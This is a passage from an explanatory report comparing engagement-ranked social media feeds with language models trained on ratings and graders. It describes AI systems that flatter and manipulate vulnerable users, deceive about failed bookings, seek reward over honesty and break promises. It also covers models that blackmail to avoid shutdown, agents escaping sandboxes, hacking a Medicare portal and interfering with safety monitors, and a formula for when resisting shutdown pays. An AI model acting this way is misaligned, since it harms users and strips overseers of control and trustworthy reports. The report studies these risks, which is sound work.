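*Social media and xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) compared Russian cities where use of the social network VK differed for reasons unrelated to local politics. Wider use led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities that were already strongly nationalist. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that the network helped perpetrators to organise.

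From January 2018, a German law known as NetzDG threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found that tweets about refugees then became 19 per cent less toxic among the quarter of users who had previously been the most toxic. Attacks on refugees fell by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of local exposure to the AfD's page. This drop was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals. Social media users' attitudes to refugees did not measurably improve.

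One per cent is small, and the law changed which content platforms removed, not how they ranked the rest. The finding about attitudes matters more for the wider argument. If a platform helps a few people who already hate refugees to find one another, violence can rise without a change in average opinion. The feed experiments measured average attitudes, so they would not have detected this.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

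To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need a case in which an existing platform changed its ranking formula for all users. Facebook did this in January 2018, when it switched to prioritising "meaningful social interactions". *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) examined what followed in Italy and the United States.

They begin with a model of why the change might polarise people. A platform ranks news items by popularity, where each click counts 1 and each like or share counts an extra amount, η:

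popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 shares, and an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 20 shares. The moderate article leads by 100 to 60 if η is 0, but the extreme one leads by 160 to 125 if η is 5. The extreme article then appears higher in the feed, where it gets still more clicks. The model assumes that people with extreme views are more willing to share, as several studies of political news have found. If everyone were equally willing to share, which may be closer to the truth for sport or cookery, a higher η would favour items near the middle and make the feed more accurate.

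Germano and colleagues used 26,558 Italian survey responses from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who relied on the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after the change. The share placing themselves outside the moderate centre was 36 per cent beforehand, and it rose by 4.6 percentage points more among those who relied on the internet. Affective polarisation also rose more in this group, by 0.12 standard deviations (0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57). The paper's text gives 0.9, but its table contradicts this. In the United States, where the surveys recorded who used Facebook, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other platforms.

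An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is more than four times the effect measured in the six-month browser-extension experiment. Germano and colleagues suggest that experiments on a few users miss such population-wide effects. Cunningham's multiplier is meant to estimate them.

However, the general election of 4 March 2018, in which populist parties did very well, is an obvious alternative explanation for the Italian result. The rise in extreme positions became statistically significant only from the third month after Facebook's change. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, but all the remaining surveys after the change took place after the election. If the campaign or the election result affected internet users differently from other people, the difference would appear in the comparison as an effect of Facebook. The Italian surveys also measured internet use in general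 rather than Facebook use, although Facebook was by far the country's largest social network.

The American result is not affected by the Italian election, but it rests on only three surveys before the change and three after it, at irregular intervals, so it is hard to tell whether Facebook users were already diverging from other people. One of the four estimates was not significant at the usual levels. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that ranking has polarised a population. Facebook had expected the change to improve people's well-being.

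### Paying people to leave

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform measure the effect of the whole platform, not of its ranking alone. In the best known, whose result on polarisation Cunningham questioned, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who left also knew less about the news and were slightly happier.

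*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment that found smaller effects. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid some of them to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote. This had close to zero effect on affective polarisation, views about specific issues, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy. Users who stayed off Facebook participated less in politics, mainly because they did less online.

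Leaving Facebook can even worsen attitudes towards other ethnic groups. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, asked people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who deactivated had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups afterwards than those who stayed on, especially if they had few offline contacts with those groups. Facebook was probably the only place where some of them met people from other groups.

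If leaving the platform entirely barely changes a person's politics, ranking cannot have had a large effect on them unless the rest of the platform offset it or the effect lasts more than six weeks after they leave. But as in the feed experiments, the people who left still lived among friends, journalists and politicians who had stayed.

The dispute over social media's effect on mental health is mainly about adolescents. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) offers some support. It found that as Facebook spread from one American college to the next in its first years, students' mental health worsened where it arrived. But a committee of the US National Academies, in *Social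 Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), judged that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. A review of experiments by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2024) likewise found no reliable benefit from cutting back on social media. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook improved adults' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. None of these studies separates the effect of ranking algorithms from that of social media use in general, and the college study is poor evidence that ranking causes harm because Facebook had no news feed until September 2006.

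### Who sees the worst content

Small average effects are less surprising if most people rarely see harmful content. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed behavioural research and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a small group strongly motivated to look for it. For example, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) found that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 American election.

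Budak and colleagues treat this as evidence against blaming algorithms, since people who go looking for extreme material would find much of it in any feed. It weakens the claim that software has driven a whole population to extremes, but it is less reassuring about violence, which needs very few people. An effect confined to the most committed 1 per cent would barely change the results of a national survey, but it could account for several hundred attacks on refugees. Budak and colleagues therefore want platforms to answer for what happens at the extremes. They also call for more research outside the United States and Europe, because moderation is often weaker elsewhere. Myanmar, the extreme case, had one moderator in 2014.

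### Whether social media weakened democracy

The broadest claim is that the spread of social media after about 2012 caused democracies to decline. Democracy has declined. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries with the help of thousands of experts, estimated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies and that the level of democracy experienced by the average person had fallen back to that of 1985.

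The timing fits less well than campaigners suggest. Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, counted more countries losing freedom than gaining it in every year from 2006 to 2024. The decline therefore began in the year Facebook opened to the general public, when few people outside a handful of rich countries used it. Social media could have made an existing decline worse, but so could the financial crisis of 2008 or governments learning from one another how to weaken courts, and a worldwide average cannot separate causes that grew at the same time.

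Differences between groups and countries are more informative. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarisation grew fastest among the oldest Americans, who were the least likely to be online. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2022), the same economists compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Polarisation rose most in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Germany, Sweden and Norway, where internet use is very high. Neither paper rules out a contribution from social media feeds, but if feeds had a strong effect everywhere, the trends should have been more consistent.

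*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covered 496 studies. Digital media use was associated with higher political participation and more exposure to news, but also with lower trust, more populism and more polarisation. The benefits were clearest in autocracies and emerging democracies, and the harms were clearest in established democracies. Most of the studies were correlational, and they looked at digital media in general, which includes newspaper websites as well as feeds ranked by algorithms.

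The spread of mobile internet provides stronger causal evidence. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) tracked its arrival in regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Where the state did not censor the internet, people's approval of their governments fell as coverage grew. In Europe, populist opposition parties also gained votes. Approval fell partly because people learned about real corruption, and such a loss of trust may be good for a democracy. The study measured access to the internet, not the effect of ranking algorithms.

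### Evidence that could isolate ranking

A platform could settle much of this by changing how it ranks posts for whole towns instead of scattered individuals, then comparing police records as well as survey answers. The trial would have to be large. At the rate of attacks in Müller and Schwarz's data, a year-long trial that gave half of Germany's municipalities a calmer ranking could reliably detect a difference of about 14 per cent or more. If attacks came in clusters, the difference would have to be larger to be detected. People also have friends in other towns, whose behaviour would make the effect harder to measure. Such a trial should test only rankings that seem likely to reduce hostility, because nobody could justify exposing a town to more hostility.

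Platforms that introduce a ranking change country by country could learn nearly as much by choosing the order at random. Facebook changed its ranking formula in January 2018 without randomising, so Germano and colleagues had to compare users with non-users and assume that nothing else had made the two groups diverge.

Records of what Facebook's feed showed people in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017 would let investigators measure how much ranking contributed to exposure to hateful posts, though not how much it contributed to the killings. They could count how many views of a hateful post came from followers, from shares by friends and from recommendations, then re-sort the same posts by date and see how many of those views would have remained. The UN mission asked Facebook to allow an independent examination of this general kind, in detailed recommendations reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR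 Myanmar report*. By August 2020 the company had begun to give UN investigators data that it had preserved in 2018. Warofka lists content from the accounts and pages Facebook had removed, but does not mention records of how the feed had ranked that content.

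## Language models trained to win approval

Developers train chatbots by scoring their replies and adjusting the model to produce more of whatever scores well. The score is a proxy objective, as engagement is for a social media feed, so the two can go wrong in similar ways.

### How ratings shape a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further to turn it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this:

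1. Trainers show the model ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and it learns to imitate them.
2. They give it a prompt and have it write responses of its own.
3. They rate each response with a set of reward signals, which cover such things as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
4. They adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then go back to step 2 with another prompt.

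Steps 2 to 4 are reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which some recommenders also use. The ratings can come from paid annotators, from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or from an automated grader that scores responses, for example by running tests on code.

People tend to give higher ratings to replies that please them, so a model trained on ratings can learn sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that such a model exploits quirks of the people who judge it, so it seems better to them without having improved.

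Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50 per cent chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.5 for quality and has a 90 per cent chance. If a thumbs-up counts half as much as quality, the honest reply wins by 1.05 to 0.95. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.3. The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could raise the weight of user ratings several times while the honest reply still wins, then start to reward flattery once the weight passes 0.75.

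A chatbot's faults are harder to correct than a feed's. X applies its ranking formula each time someone refreshes the page, so a new weight takes effect at once. Reward signals shape a chatbot only during training, but the habits they produce persist afterwards, even in conversations that nobody rates. To correct them, the developer has to retrain the model, give it new instructions or go back to an older version.

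### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift but reported no experiment that removed them alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

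OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

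The trial with users was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had used the same kind of ratings to train the updated model. People enjoy being flattered, so a model that has learned to flatter will do well on such a test. The testers' vague unease was more useful because it didn't depend on those ratings.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

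OpenAI never lost control of GPT-4o in the strict sense. The model did nothing to prevent its replacement, and the company replaced it even though its early measures of user approval had been favourable. Facebook was slower to act on its staff's warnings about the 2018 ranking change, but OpenAI had an easier decision. The fault was obvious within a weekend, a working older version was available, and there is little sign that going back to it harmed the company much. These advantages would not help with a fault that developed over months or affected only a few users.

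In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people tire of. But a long-horizon objective can also give a chatbot an incentive for user tampering, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it for years.

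### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the worst effects that training on user ratings could have. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The same model also played the users and rated the replies, except in conversations where users wanted advice on a risky choice, when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did both. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

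| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the choice and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

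The third setting is the closest to user tampering, because the model's advice changes what the user does and so affects later ratings. The setting is also unrealistic, as the researchers admit, because the simulated users had a good experience whenever they made the harmful choice.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then changed the mix of users so that most would not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent would, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training rewards this because treating the two groups differently earns good ratings from both. On a service with 100 million users, 2 per cent would be two million people, yet an average over all conversations would hardly change.

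Standard tests did not detect the problem. With 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than the original model's. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the test scores.

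Another remedy, using a separate language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users might never suspect such advice, though they would eventually discover a missing ticket.

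Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers included descriptions implying that some were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which real users don't come with. But the model still learned to target vulnerable users without this cue, and a commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversation has more information about a user than a short description provides. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study of human raters by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on ratings made models better at persuading people that wrong answers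 were right. The experiments show that a model can learn this strategy through ordinary training when some users reward it, but they don't show how many real users do.

### Competing for an audience

A company or political campaign might train a language model on whatever wins customers or votes. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* (Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off). They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. One training method used only the winning versions, while the other, text feedback, also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

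The trained models usually beat the untrained ones, by modest margins. They also made more false or harmful statements, although they were instructed to stay truthful. After training with text feedback, a model wrote a pitch describing a watch case as silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

The abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and that a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The first two figures come from different training runs of Llama. The 6.3 per cent increase means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests with the untrained one, instead of half. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of the total, or about three more in every thousand.

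Results with text feedback, taken from the same run in each row, give a clearer picture:

| Model and task | Contests won by the trained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
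| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In the last row, Llama became more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require false claims. In the first row, Qwen's pitches became less accurate and hardly more successful. False claims also increased in the other four cases, but mostly from a low base.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. This is close to the simulated result, so the simulated customers were a reasonable stand-in for real ones in the sales test. El and Zou did not run the same check on the election and social media results. The simulation also left out refunds, bad reviews and lawsuits, any of which would make a false claim about silicone less profitable.

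### Learning to please the grader

Much recent training uses automated graders instead of human ratings, especially for code. These graders can still reward something other than what the developer wants, even though they can't be flattered the way people can. Researchers call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that does what its developers intend.

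*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model puts the grader's wishes ahead of its developers'. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy does what it believes the grader wants, the model is putting the grader first.

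The researchers used saved versions from early and late in the training of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish a coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
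|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it read any invented documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. Teaching a model this could make it more honest, but its honesty would then depend on its belief that a grader is checking.

A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the increase was smaller and less certain on some tasks. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little on average.

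These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. Models also differ greatly. On one choice of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points, but shifted the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 by only 2. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a repeat of the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, which did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

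The amount and variety of training might explain the difference. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

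Suppose a developer can run 10,000 rounds of training. A habit that is useful for only one kind of task can be rewarded in 1,000 rounds if the training is spread evenly over ten kinds of task, but in only ten rounds if it is spread over 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader wants can be rewarded in all 10,000 rounds either way, so its advantage over narrow habits grows as the tasks become more varied. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

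If variety in training does favour reward-seeking, as predicted, that is a problem for developers, who usually add variety to keep a model from learning the wrong lesson from a narrow set of examples. But honesty and a real interest in the user's task are also useful across many tasks, so variety might favour them too. The framework does not imply that training always produces reward-seeking.

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test AI, and the late version of o3 sometimes wrote explicitly about what its grader would accept. Social media feeds offer no real precedent for this, since X's ranking model predicts replies but doesn't model the engineers who chose the weights. Højmark and colleagues warn that a language model that reasons about its grader could do well on safety tests because it recognises them as tests. The same tendency might contribute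 to AI agents' unauthorised actions, when breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish a task.

### Persuasion at scale

Someone who wants to change minds can train a model directly to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. These gains are relative, so a 51 per cent gain would turn an 8-point shift in opinion into a shift of about 12 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less, which is mildly reassuring to anyone worried that AI will exploit personal weaknesses.

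The models persuaded mostly by producing a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. El and Zou had found much the same trade-off with simulated audiences, while this study used real people. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. A campaign would first have to get people's attention, which social media feeds control.

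Coordinated AI accounts could be a way to win approval. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn that large groups of these accounts could join online communities, keep up believable identities for a long time and create a false impression that most people agree. This would exploit a platform's recommendation algorithm as well as its users, because replies from fake accounts count as engagement until the platform detects the accounts.

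Known campaigns have been less impressive. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes two that combined AI with older methods. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention.

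Getting other people to pass on the material worked in both campaigns, while mass-produced comments, the part that AI makes cheapest, achieved the least. But OpenAI's account covers only operators who used its product and got caught. The most successful campaigns may be the hardest to detect, and a capable group could run an open model on its own computers, where OpenAI couldn't detect it.

### Companionship and trust

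People may be more open to influence from a chatbot they regard as a friend. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this correlation may arise because lonely people are more likely to seek company from a chatbot. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so few can have had only a chatbot for a friend.

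After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. These changes are substantial and address OpenAI's mistake, but they will work best against obvious flattery. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a general test can miss manipulation aimed at a small minority of users, so developers also need to examine conversations with the people most likely to be vulnerable.

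Developers also have a commercial reason to make chatbots honest. A social media platform can earn money from users who despise everything in their feed, as long as they keep scrolling. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions depends more on trust, and programmers may cancel if they discover that a model has misled them about its code. This probably makes chatbots more honest about things customers can check. It protects people much less when they ask whether to leave a marriage or stop taking a medicine, because flattery can increase their trust and it may take years to discover that the advice was wrong.

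## AI agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent can act without waiting for anyone, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. In an agent, a language model reads its instructions and a list of tools, then writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. A long task can take hundreds of these steps, and people may not look at any of them until the end.

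According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months further ahead than the gym normally allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that one user could cancel another's place, and it cancelled a stranger's. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, noted that he had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the assistant could not undo it.

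An AI agent can do anything its tools allow, including things that neither its developer nor its user has thought of. It therefore has more ways to go wrong than a social media feed, which can only show somebody the wrong post.

### The theoretical case for loss of control

Researchers argued that such systems might resist their owners before the systems existed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to acquire resources, protect itself and keep people from changing the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system may have no goal that people would find worthwhile. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop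 people switching it off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if people leave it running, and a 10 per cent chance that they will switch it off first. If it accepts that risk, it finishes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. It could instead try to disable the switch, knowing that people will shut it down at once if the attempt fails. If the attempt works with probability s, the agent finishes 0.9 × s of the time, which is better than 81 per cent only when s is above 90 per cent. More generally, if people will switch it off with probability q, resisting pays when

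s > 1 − q

The difficulty of the task cancels out of the formula, so the result is the same for curing malaria and for counting paper clips. The formula also implies that an agent with a 50 per cent chance of disabling its switch should leave the switch alone. Such an agent would look just like one that accepts correction, until it became capable enough to benefit from resisting. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger system with the same goal would behave.

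The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The system plans, choosing actions for their later results.
2. Its goal differs from what people want and gives no weight to letting them correct it.
3. It knows that people could stop or change it.
4. It has actions available that could prevent this.
5. Those actions are likely enough to succeed.

Social media feeds met at most the first two conditions. A long-horizon recommender such as YouTube's optimises for later rewards as well as immediate ones, and engagement differs from what users want. But a feed can only choose which items to show, and it learns from users' clicks, not from engineers' discussions about replacing it, so no feed has had the information or the tools to avoid being switched off.

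Present-day agents come closer to meeting Omohundro's assumptions. They plan, they can run programs, and they have learned from a great deal of text about how companies train and shut down AI. The second assumption, that an agent consistently pursues a goal, is the hardest to establish for them. Developers train models to follow instructions and accept correction, so an agent may not have any single goal that it would defend. Many tasks, such as booking a gym class, are also too small to benefit from more computing power. Omohundro described how a system that consistently maximises some goal would behave, but did not settle whether training produces such a system.

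Laboratory tests have produced behaviour similar to what was predicted. The Jerusalem Post reported that in 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and observed blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of the scenarios it tested. This mostly happened when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, after reading in company emails that it would be shut down, the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

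Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and said that newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the model was imitating a familiar story and had not necessarily worked out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal. Better training text could then remove the behaviour. Removing it would be much harder if any capable planner tended to work it out independently.

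### How long a task agents can complete

An agent that can complete only short tasks is unlikely to outwit people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

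The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the latest estimate of 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which would put the latest one anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

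*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, the early part of METR's graph of AI time horizons overstates progress, but the recent part does not.

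Models are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness is only partly reassuring, because an agent can be good at getting into a computer system and poor at judging whether it should. Several of the incidents of 2026 look like examples of this.

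### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In the first to attract wide attention, which came to light in July, two OpenAI models left a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and four other platforms. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists unauthorised access, disruption and the removal of data among the results. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic published longer accounts of their incidents. These put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on tasks so hard, or even impossible, that the agents cheated, according to ITPro's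 *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had an agent look up public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent tried several ways of getting the information and gained access to non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, by making the server run its instructions without a password. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and investigators had found no evidence by late September that the agent had reached personal data. OpenAI's models also accessed the sites of other Australian agencies that month, and the company identified four in all, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

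According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent got in on 18 June and nobody noticed for about eight weeks. OpenAI found out in mid-August while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox at the agency concerned. Staff read the email the next day and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) on 15 September, 89 days after the agent got in. The government's own handling accounts for five of those days.

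OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the unauthorised access happened during its internal training and evaluation. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This explains about four weeks of the delay. The other eight are more worrying because OpenAI did not yet know about the access. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security told Coker that if such a well-resourced laboratory could not see what its own agent was doing, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

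In October, OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which agents had interfered with its safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in security exercises built by the same outside partner. It gave each model a fictional target machine and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but somebody had configured the environment wrongly and the connection was open. The instructions also failed to list which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic described what happened in an assessment published on 9 September:

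| Model | What it did to real systems | What it made of its situation |
|---|---|---|
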